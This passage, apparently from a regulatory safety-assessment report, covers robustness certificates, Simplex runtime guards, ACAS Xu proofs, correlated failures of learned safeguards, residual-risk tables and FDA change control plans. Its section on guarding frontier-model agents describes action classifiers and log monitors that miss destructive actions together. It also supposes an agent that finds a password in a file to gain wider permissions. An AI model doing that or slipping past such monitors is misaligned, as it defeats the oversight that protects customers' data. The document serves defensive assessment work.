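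RoMA's reported accuracy is good for moderate failure rates. Its estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on small collision-avoidance networks where researchers could calculate it. In a test with typing errors, it estimated that a language model's answers were stable 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points matters little when the failure rate is around 5%, but it is far too large for Levy and Perl's main example, an emergency braking system that is allowed to fail once in a billion hours.

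Levy and Perl correctly say that Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind gRoMA's margin, lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples such a target needs. For 99% confidence, it needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. The example also compares a limit per hour with a failure rate per image. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so the limit for each image would have to be far lower. Levy and Perl present the braking case as an illustration and report no measurements from it.

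A more basic problem is that the method, as described, starts only from inputs that the network already gets right. If a network misses 5% of pedestrians in clear photographs, those photographs are excluded before the test begins. For the invented classifier, the 15 missed actions would be excluded and the certificate would cover only the other 285. It would show how stable the correct answers are, but the regulator would still need to know how often the classifier is wrong.

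The proposal handles some of the assumptions behind test results better than others. It handles updates well, because the developer can repeat an automated test whenever the system changes materially. Random changes to each input also help with independence, although Levy and Perl admit that sampling may miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly. Users who adapt are a bigger problem, because the certificate excludes deliberate attacks and any input outside the agreed range, and it lapses if conditions of use shift materially. Scoring is straightforward for a classifier whose inputs have known labels, but an agent working through a long task gives no single confidence score for RoMA to analyse, and someone still has to decide whether the agent had approval.

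Language models raise a further difficulty because their scores often don't follow the bell curve when testers add typing errors, even after adjustment. The formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl suggest testing a related kind of change whose scores do fit the curve, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. That may make a formal guarantee possible, but the certificate would not cover the typing errors customers will still make.

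A regulator could adopt the order of the two stages without the bell curve. For the invented classifier, it would publish the limit of one miss in 100 and define which databases, permissions and kinds of request the limit covers. It would then draw new destructive actions from that range and count the misses, including those on unaltered inputs. The regulator should keep the test cases private so that the developer can't train on them, and draw new ones after each update.

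## Checking what proofs and runtime guards leave to learning

Developers cannot run enough tests to show that a system fails only once in a billion hours, so those who must meet that rate need to offer more than test results. They may prove a property of the learned component, or add a runtime guard that takes over when the component goes wrong. Either can greatly reduce how much depends on learning, but some dependence usually remains, and the assessor has to find it.

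### A simple controller that can take over

The classic runtime guard is the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out its principle in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Suppose an untrusted program sorts a list of numbers. A few lines of ordinary code can check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers. If the check fails, the system runs a slow sorting program that engineers have proved correct, so the final list is always right, however bad the untrusted program is.

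A moving machine is harder to guard because nobody can check a steering command against a right answer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a three-part approach to this problem. A high-performance controller, which may be learned, normally runs the machine. A simple safe controller can take over, typically to stop the machine. A monitor switches between them, and it must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

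The braking car needs 30 metres to stop safely from 20 metres per second. Suppose a learned controller drives it and the monitor checks ten times a second. Between checks, the controller could accelerate at, say, 3 metres per second squared, which would bring the car 2 metres closer and add almost a metre to its stopping distance. The monitor must therefore switch to braking at about 33 metres, because at 30 the car may no longer be able to stop in time.

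Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, spell out what such a guarantee assumes. For the car, it comes to four conditions:

- **A known safe region.** The car starts in a state from which the safe controller can always avoid a crash, and engineers know which states those are.
- **A correct switch.** The monitor allows an action only if the car will still be in the safe region afterwards.
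- **A working fallback.** The brakes deliver the deceleration that the calculation assumes.
- **True measurements.** The monitor receives the real speed and distance.

If all four hold, the car is safe at every step, because it either takes an action that keeps it in the safe region or brakes. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so it holds however unreliable that controller is.

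Each condition needs its own evidence. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the switching rule is only as good as the engineers' description of the region from which the fallback can recover. The guard interrupts constantly if they draw this region too small and acts too late if they draw it too large. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a safety case must also examine the sensors, power supply and processors that the controllers share, because controllers that are separate on a diagram are not necessarily independent.

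Cima and colleagues doubt that the design suits every system. Braking to a stop is simple, but may not be the safest response on a motorway or a runway. Recognising danger can also be as hard as the learned component's own task, in which case the monitor is no easier to verify than the component. Even a perfect monitor only catches failures and does not make the learned component perform well.

### When the guard has to see

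Measurements are the most common way that a safety guarantee comes to depend on learning again. If the guard gets its distances from the same network that missed the grey van, it will calculate that the road is clear and leave the learned controller in charge.

A guard can avoid relying on learning by using a detector that engineers can analyse. In Perception Simplex, the predecessor of Bansal and colleagues' design, the guard uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a geometric algorithm with no learned parts. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. It is therefore certain to detect small obstacles only at close range, which limits how fast the car may go. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away,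 so it does not cover a child running into the road.

This guard also brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. To avoid that, Bansal and colleagues let it use the output of a learned lane detector. They prove that the car remains safe when the learned obstacle detector fails, provided the lane detector is right. They also prove that the guarantee is lost if the guard takes information from a learned component that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault can then mislead both the guard and the obstacle detector. If such a fault has a 50% chance of misleading the guard, and a missed obstacle has a 90% chance of leading to a bad plan, the risk in that situation rises from zero to 45%.

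Bansal and colleagues reasonably defend the use of lane detection by comparing it to the brakes, since a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. The lane detector still belongs on the dependency list, because an error could make the guard treat an obstacle straight ahead as one in the next lane. In their driving simulation, a single end-to-end driving model also produced both the lane and obstacle detections, so an assessor should ask whether one fault could make both wrong.

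### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each has 300 hidden units and, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), about 13,000 parameters.

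*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove properties of neural networks whose hidden units pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Once we fix which units are "on", meaning that they pass on their input, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a stated property and rules out large groups of combinations together. If the search finishes without finding such an input, the property holds for every input in the stated range, which testing could not show.

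| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks in each version |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
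| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

The last result exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the engineers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 failures, by contrast, occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The researchers later judged this acceptable, so the property itself was wrong. An assessor cannot learn from a software proof whether the property was the right one to prove.

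Katz and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the five numbers were exact, and they covered one piece of advice at a time. Reluplex also rounds its arithmetic, and they acknowledge they could not guarantee that rounding errors did not affect the results. Most importantly, they did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined that question assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions and found ordinary starting positions that could lead to them. The prototype was therefore unsafe even in conditions far easier than real flight. They could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only with tighter limits on the aircraft's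 speed.

### How far verification has come

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools in the latest one. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, along with far larger image classifiers such as VGG-16.

The questions about images are much narrower, however. Typically, the question is whether a classifier gives the same label to one image after any small change to its pixels. A proof for one photograph of a van doesn't cover the next photograph, or show that the original label was right. Engineers can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles, but nobody can write down every set of pixels that shows a van. Faster tools will not remove this obstacle. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

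Because of rounding, a borderline case may count as a violation on one computer and not on another, so the organisers check each claimed counterexample by running the network on a fixed software version. A regulator should therefore ask whether a proof covers the network as deployed, including the arithmetic of the hardware that will run it.

Another approach is to verify only part of a guarantee at a time. Some controllers come with a learned safety certificate, a function that gives each state of the system a score. If the certificate is valid, every safe starting state scores zero or more, every unsafe state scores below zero, and the system can never move from a score of zero or more to one below zero. Checking every state quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows, since a grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has a trillion points. *Formal Verification of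 Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking only the states that the system could reach in the next few moments, and warning if the certificate fails there.

An invalid certificate then leads to a warning instead of an accident, so safety no longer depends on how well the certificate was trained. It now requires a correct prediction of where the system could go, a check that finishes in time, and a fail-safe that works from wherever the system is when the warning comes.

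### A tracker and a detector around a network

Cima and colleagues show how ordinary software can support a network that nobody can verify completely. Their example, from the company Daedalean, finds other aircraft in camera images. The software cuts each image into tiles, and the network draws a box around every aircraft it detects and gives a confidence score. The network handles only single images, so a tracker, which is not learned, connects the boxes over time. The tracker starts a tentative track from one detection and confirms it when more follow, so it can discard a stray false alarm. If the network misses the aircraft in a few images, the tracker estimates its position.

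The tracker's mathematics assumes that the network's errors average out to zero and that an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely. These assumptions fail in conditions that were rare in the training data. There, the network may miss the same helicopter in every image, just as a car's network may miss the same ivy-covered stop sign, which leaves the tracker with no detections to use. If the tracker uses the network's confidence scores, it also assumes that they are accurate. Detections with 70% confidence should be wrong about 30% of the time, but the scores from large modern networks are often inaccurate.

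An out-of-distribution detector, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, is meant to catch such conditions. It can compare altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast with the expected ranges. But an image can have normal brightness and contrast and still show something absent from the training data. Each tile contains 786,432 numbers, and a few summary measures leave out most of that information. A learned detector can pick up more, but it needs its own row on the dependency list. Both kinds of detector assume that the developer correctly identified the real operating conditions.

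Cima and colleagues consider the detector essential and want developers to estimate how many unfamiliar images it will miss. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, advises against relying heavily on such detectors, because those that depend on training data have many of the same problems as the AI they monitor. The two positions are compatible if a safety case credits a detector only with the share of unfamiliar inputs it has been shown to catch. Adelard's advice is the better rule when that share has not been measured.

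The severity of a failure can depend on whether the system detects it. Cima and colleagues consider an autonomous aircraft that loses its traffic alerts while another aircraft is on a collision course. They rate the failure as hazardous if the system reports the loss and catastrophic if it does not. They conclude that the network, tracker and detector together need a high assurance level, and that a separate guard should not lower that level.

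### Guards on frontier models

The gateway around the hypothetical AI agent resembles a Simplex design. The agent is the high-performing part, and the fallback is to hold the action until someone approves it, which is simple and usually safe. But the switch between them is the action classifier, which is learned, as are most guards on frontier models. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

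Adelard describes an alternative for simple systems, making every possible output tolerable. If a valve physically cannot open beyond a safe flow rate, no output from the AI that controls it can cause a flood. A permission limit does the same for an agent, because the database rejects a deletion from an account that has no right to delete. Such limits also block useful work, since a customer may have bought the agent partly to delete old records.

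| Guard on the agent | Learned? | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Action classifier | Yes | It recognises every destructive action |
| Log monitor | Yes | The logs are complete and it recognises the damage in them |
| Account with no right to delete or overwrite | No | The settings are right and the agent has no other way in |
| Backup outside the agent's reach | No | The backup is recent and staff can restore it |
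| Stop button | No | Someone presses it in time and stopping is safe |

A guard with no learned parts can still depend on learning indirectly. If staff press the stop button only when the log monitor alerts them, the button is no more reliable than the monitor. Stopping the agent can also do harm, for instance if it is halfway through moving a customer's records to a new database. A capable agent may find a password in a file and use it to get into an account with wider permissions, so the assessor should ask what the agent can reach as well as what its own account allows.

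### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger assurance for advanced AI and have proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, according to the world model, the actions meet the specification. The proof may set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

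The AI that chooses the actions can be learned, since the proof covers what it does. The world model may also be learned, or people may write it with an AI's help. The specification can be learned from human judgements, but the guarantee then depends on how well that training worked. A learned system may search for the proof, since ordinary software can check it. The assessor should examine the world model and the specification most closely, because if either is wrong, the proof can be valid without showing that the system is safe.

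Critics doubt that anyone can model an open world accurately enough, especially one full of people, or define "harm" precisely enough to prove its absence. They also doubt that proofs can scale to AI models as large as today's. Supporters reply that a world model can be conservative instead of exact, allowing for more outcomes than will occur. They would prove the safety of a particular plan or a small controller, not of the whole frontier model, and have the system switch to a safe action if events depart from the world model's predictions.

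The reply about size is convincing because it avoids the hardest proofs. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division for robots and vehicles, in which large models assist and other tools check their output wherever someone can define what is correct. The reply about caution is weaker because someone still has to show that the world model allows for everything that could happen, and Zheng and colleagues warn that errors in perception inevitably carry over into such models.

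The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks with written rules. For the invented agent, a verifier could prove that a script deletes only rows in a table that the customer has approved for deletion, because the database's rules are known exactly, but it could not prove that the customer will never need those rows. No existing world model or specification would support a proof that a model will never help anyone build a weapon.

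### Questions for the assessor

A developer that claims a proof or an independent guard should be able to answer these questions in writing:

1. What exactly does the proof say, and could the harm still happen if it is true?
2. Which inputs does it cover, and does it apply to the version that customers will use?
3. Where do the guard's measurements come from, and is any of those sources learned?
4. What does the fallback do, and from which situations has someone shown that it works?
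5. Which data, models, sensors or staff does the guard share with the component it watches?
6. If the learned component produced the worst output it could, what would stop the harm?

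## Adding up the residual risk

Once each safeguard has a miss rate from its own tests, the assessor has to work out how much harm gets past all of them together. Multiplying the miss rates can give an answer that is several times too low.

In the invented developer's logs, one task in 1,000 involves a destructive action. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that training has no effect and the agent never asks for approval, so a million tasks contain 1,000 unapproved attempts. The action classifier and the log monitor each miss 5% of destructive actions. The monitor checks the logs only afterwards, but suppose the developer keeps a copy of deleted data for a week. A loss then becomes permanent only if the classifier lets the action through and the monitor also fails to alert staff in time.

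The classifier lets 50 of the 1,000 attempts through. If the monitor misses 5% of those, 2.5 losses per million tasks become permanent. But the monitor's 5% miss rate is an average over all destructive actions, and it may be higher for these 50 because the classifier has already missed them. If the monitor misses 40% of them, 20 losses per million tasks become permanent, eight times as many.

### Why learned safeguards fail together

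When several safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists the usual sources: a shared supply such as electricity, a shared location, a shared working principle and a shared human error. Its main example is the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which one event disrupted all the safety systems, however diverse or well separated they were.

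Learned safeguards have their own versions of these. A classifier and a monitor built on the same base model share a working principle. If both were trained on similar data, they have similar gaps, and if the same staff labelled that data, they inherit the same mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If the classifier that screens a model's inputs cannot read it, the one that screens the outputs cannot either, so miss rates measured in English are a poor guide to the risk in India.

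Two safeguards can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one destructive action in eight is hidden inside a script, and a classifier and a monitor each miss 40% of the hidden actions and none of the rest. Each then misses 5% of destructive actions overall. But any action the classifier misses must be hidden, so the monitor has a 40% chance of missing it too.

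Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the theorists Eckhardt and Lee showed engineers could not assume this, partly because programmers tend to misread the same ambiguous passages of a specification. In later experiments, the versions failed together more often than chance would explain.

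*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines how errors overlap among six rule-based and language-model checks on agents' actions. It could not determine how much of the overlap came from hard cases and how much from weaknesses shared by particular checks. The remedy depends on the cause, because a third model from another company might not share a particular weakness but would still tend to get the hard cases wrong.

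### Whether a different supplier helps

Safeguards made by different companies may not be independent, although a developer may cite the different makers as evidence that they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

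These studies compare models' mistakes, but a regulator needs to know how often all the safeguards fail on the same case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. For 98.4% of its questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, so all 15 failed on the other 1.6%, or about one in 60. If each model had got half the questions wrong independently of the others, all 15 would have failed on about one in 33,000.

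The rule for combining safeguards also matters. In the same study, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). A safety system should therefore let any one safeguard raise the alarm, even though this causes more false alarms.

Training safeguards to differ helps, but not enough to justify multiplying their miss rates. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, a 2021 study, describes an attempt to train image classifiers to fail on different inputs. Even a correlation of 0.07 between their failures was too high for the researchers to assume independence. For two safeguards that each miss 5% of attempts, that correlation would more than double the joint misses, from 2.5 per 1,000 attempts if failures were independent to 5.8.

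A second safeguard is still worth having. In the example, the monitor reduces permanent losses from 50 to 20. But a crude check that misses 40% of cases at random would reduce them just as much in its place, even though the monitor misses only 5%. A developer might do better to add a cheap rule-based check than another excellent model.

### Measuring the overlap

The developer can measure the 40% directly by running the classifier's 300 test actions to completion on a test system, including those the classifier would have blocked, and giving the logs to the monitor.

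| | Monitor catches | Monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 276 | 9 |
| Classifier misses | 9 | 6 |

Each safeguard misses 15 of the 300 actions, so separate reports would each show a 5% miss rate but not the overlap. The monitor misses 6 of the 15 actions that the classifier misses. If it had only a 5% chance of missing each of those 15, it would miss six or more less than once in 10,000 such tests.

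The size of the overlap is much less certain than its existence. The monitor missed 6 of the 15 cases that the classifier missed, or 40%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 68%. The developer can also count joint misses directly, which gives 6 in 300, or 2%, with an interval that corresponds to about 7 to 43 permanent losses per million tasks. To estimate the 40% figure to within ten percentage points, it would need about 90 classifier misses, which means testing some 1,800 destructive actions. It could reach that number sooner by collecting cases that the classifier misses in use, provided that it finds them by some means other than the monitor.

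*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap again whenever a developer updates either model. An update that improves both safeguards on easy cases would lower both miss rates but might leave the six joint misses unchanged.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes scoring systems of voting programs by the share they achieve of the benefit expected under independence. By a similar measure, the monitor scores 63%, because it stopped 30 of the 50 losses and would have been expected to stop 47.5 if failures were independent. That score can sound respectable even though the system had eight times the expected losses, so a regulator should also ask for the losses themselves.

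### A limit on what extra layers can claim

Developers may instead add more layers, but these help less if they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if they were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. They also compared seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended. Three that take few resources to apply to today's models, including training on human feedback, shared almost all the weaknesses they considered. A developer could easily count these three as separate layers, though the analysis is theoretical and, as Dung and Mai stress, exploratory.

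ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets a cut-off for such claims. It says that, in general, nobody should claim that common causes will defeat a system less often than once in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel systems, the cut-off may have to be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR describes the figure as a judgement and would consider a lower failure rate in exceptional cases with strong data. A plant that needs more reliability than the cut-off allows must have at least two independent safety measures.

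Suppose the developer installed five classifiers that each missed 5% of attempts. Multiplying those rates would give one joint miss in 3.2 million attempts. But a regulator that applied the cut-off of one in 1,000, which seems right for something so complex and new, would not accept a claim of fewer than one permanent loss per million tasks. At ten million tasks a year, that is ten losses, and the developer has said it will tolerate one. A sixth classifier would not lower the figure the regulator would accept, so the developer would need a different kind of protection.

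### When the assumptions may be wrong

The figure of 20 losses per million still assumes that the 300 test actions resemble what happens on customers' systems. If they don't, both safeguards could be far worse than they look. The assessor can include this possibility with a standard formula, in which "they" means the assumptions:

P(harm) = P(harm if they hold) × P(they hold) + P(harm if they fail) × P(they fail)

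Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests were unrepresentative, and that the safeguards do nothing if they were. All 1,000 attempts per million tasks would then cause permanent losses. Across both cases, the expected total is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69 permanent losses per million tasks.

| Chance that the tests were unrepresentative | Losses per million if the safeguards then do nothing | Losses per million if they still stop half |
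|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 30 | 25 |
| 5% | 69 | 44 |
| 20% | 216 | 116 |

In the 5% case, 50 of the 69 losses come from the doubt about the tests. Those 50 would remain even if both safeguards scored perfectly on the same tests. Giving the agent credit for its training would not help much either. If the agent asks first in 99% of cases, the 20 losses fall to 0.2. But evidence can have common-cause failures, just as safeguards can, and a flaw that made all the tests unrepresentative would invalidate that 99% too. The total would still be about 50.

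The figure of 69 averages two very different situations. At ten million tasks a year, the developer would most likely cause about 200 permanent losses, with a 1 in 20 chance of causing 10,000. A regulator should see both numbers, since it might accept 200 losses but refuse to risk 10,000.

### Tiny risks and flawed arguments

Doubt about a safety argument matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

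One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. A developer's safety case has usually had less outside scrutiny than a published paper, and the developer has more to gain from the result.

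Flaws can arise in the background theory, the model of the particular situation or the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The figure of 2.5 losses per million came from a modelling error. The multiplication was correct, but the model treated the safeguards as independent when they were not.

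*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. People make mistakes far more often than that, so such a figure cannot include the chance of a mistake. A frontier developer's claim of a one in a billion chance of catastrophe would have the same problem.

Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a flaw in the argument could mean the true risk is lower than claimed. They reply that a claimed risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it could be too low by far more. The second objection is that some chance of error always remains. They accept this, but reply that a second, independent argument reduces that chance.

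For the agent, an independent argument could come from running a script on customers' systems every day to look for deletions with no recorded approval. This is the same script suggested for checking the test tasks. Unrepresentative tests of the two models would not affect the script. If it missed 10% of losses in either situation, the total would fall from 69 to about 7. Another thousand test tasks like the existing ones would leave most of the 69 in place.

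### Ways of stating confidence

If a developer expresses its doubt as a probability, as above, the assessor can put it into the formula, compare it with other doubts and later check whether claims with a stated 5% doubt fail about one time in 20. But the number may look more precise than it is, especially if it came from a model. Adelard warns that the "confidence values" many AI models produce are not probabilities and should not be used in reliability calculations.

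Experts agree more easily on words such as "low", "moderate" and "high" than on numbers, partly because each expert can mean something different by them. A regulator that allows these words should define each as a numerical range. If "low" can mean anything from one in 20 to one in 10,000, it covers both a disaster and a minor correction in the table above.

A regulator that uses a conservative bound does not have to estimate the doubt. ONR's cut-off is such a bound, and ONR also expects safety cases to include a margin for uncertainty. Bounds are simple to enforce and hard for developers to manipulate, but they apply equally to careful and careless developers. A margin of two or three times would also not have covered the eightfold error from assuming independence.

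A list of open doubts records reasons that a single number leaves out. A developer who reads "No test involved a customer's own scripts" knows what to test next, but could not learn that from "5%". The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* similarly says that where the data may not be suitable, the safety case should examine the evidence and record its limitations. But the doubts in a list cannot be added up, and a long list may look worse than a short one that leaves out the most serious doubt. The best form for a regulator is probably a list that gives a probability range for each important doubt.

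Critics object that such probabilities are invented. Nobody measured the 5%, and a different guess would have given a different total. A critic of the developer could pick 20% instead and make almost any system look unacceptable. Estimates of severity have the same problem. Lee and colleagues note that people discussing AI safety often infer how severe a harm would be with little empirical evidence.

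Leaving the term out is also a guess, because it sets the chance of error to zero, the one value everybody knows is wrong. This justifies including the term, but not any particular number. A regulator could get a better estimate by recording how often developers' earlier test results failed to hold up in use. If 2 of the last 40 had failed, 5% would be a reasonable starting point.

The assessor can also work backwards from the loss rate the regulator would accept. If that rate is 30 per million, the claim passes only if the chance that the tests are unrepresentative is below about 1%. Experts who cannot choose between 3% and 10% can still agree that the chance is above 1%, so the claim fails.

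### A table the regulator could require

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no figure for acceptable residual risk, and neither does any rule for AI agents, so the developer would have to state in the table whose limit it uses. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers normally set an acceptable level of risk and document the risks formally. The developer would complete the table, and a named person would sign each entry that rests on judgement. Figures below are per million tasks unless otherwise noted, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

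| Line | Entry for the agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Permanent loss of customer data through an action nobody approved | The developer's claim, with a one-week copy of deleted data |
| Limit | 0.1 | The developer tolerates one loss a year in ten million tasks |
| Unapproved attempts | 1,000 | Usage logs, with no credit for the agent's training |
| Let through by the classifier | 50 (30 to 80) | 15 misses in 300 test actions |
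| Also missed by the monitor | 20 (7 to 43) | 6 joint misses in the same 300 actions |
| Result if misses were independent | 2.5 | For comparison only; the tests contradict it |
| Main doubt | 5% chance that the tests were unrepresentative | Signed judgement, with reasons and a range |
| Losses if that doubt is correct | 1,000 | Assumes that the safeguards then do nothing |
| Total, including the doubt | 69 | The formula above |
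| Doubts without a number | Deliberate attacks; copies that staff cannot restore; customers' own scripts | For each, a named person and a date for resolving it |
| Result | Exceeds the limit about 690 times | Even the 7 at the bottom of the joint-miss range is 70 times the limit |

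## Approving a model that will change: medical devices

A residual-risk table describes one version of a system. If the developer retrains its action classifier, the 5% miss rate is for a model that customers no longer use, and the regulator has to decide how much of the old assessment still applies. Medical device regulators face this decision often, because manufacturers keep improving the models that analyze scans and heart traces. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed procedure for it. A manufacturer can submit a change control plan with its device that lists which changes it may make later and which tests each change must pass first.

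### Three routes to the American market

A device's route to market depends mainly on its risk. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can use the De Novo route, and later devices may cite it as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them through 510(k).

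On all three routes, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. This suits a hip implant, which rarely changes. But retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the new version may give a different answer on any scan, and nobody can list in advance which answers will differ. A manufacturer that has to reapply after each retraining may also leave a known weakness unfixed.

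The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a basis in law in December 2022.

### What goes into a change control plan

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It is final but not binding, and it covers all three routes. A plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again, if it follows the plan exactly.

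The description lists a few specific, testable changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) gives as examples improvements in measured performance, compatibility with more kinds of input, and better performance for a defined group of patients. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, whereas aviation regulators still refuse models that learn in service.

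For each change, the protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect and label data, retrain the model, test the result, release the update, and tell users about it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, explains these steps in detail. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original.

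Comparing each update with the original device prevents a slow decline. Suppose a device finds 92% of cases, and each update may be up to five percentage points worse than the version before. Five updates could lower the detection rate to 67% without breaking the rule. If every version has to stay within five points of the original, none can fall below 87%.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless on their own may cause harm when combined. For instance, retraining to reduce false alarms could make a model less likely to flag faint shadows, and a newly supported scanner could produce fainter images.

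### Retraining a scan reader for a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that flags head scans showing a bleed, so that radiologists read those scans first. The FDA cleared the software for two makes of scanner, and the company's plan allows it to add a third after retraining the software. In the original tests, the software found 92% of bleeds and left 90% of the other scans unflagged.

Before collecting new data, the company fixes the pass thresholds and the number of test scans. To allow for chance, it applies each threshold to the lower end of the 95% interval instead of the measured rate. The test scans come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Radiologists label them, and the engineers who retrain the model cannot see them.

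| Check on the retrained model | Lower end must be at least | Result | Lower end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, new scanner | 87% | 368 of 400 (92%) | 89% | Pass |
| Scans without a bleed left unflagged, new scanner | 85% | 720 of 800 (90%) | 88% | Pass |
| Bleeds found, two original scanners | 87% | 534 of 600 (89%) | 86% | Fail |

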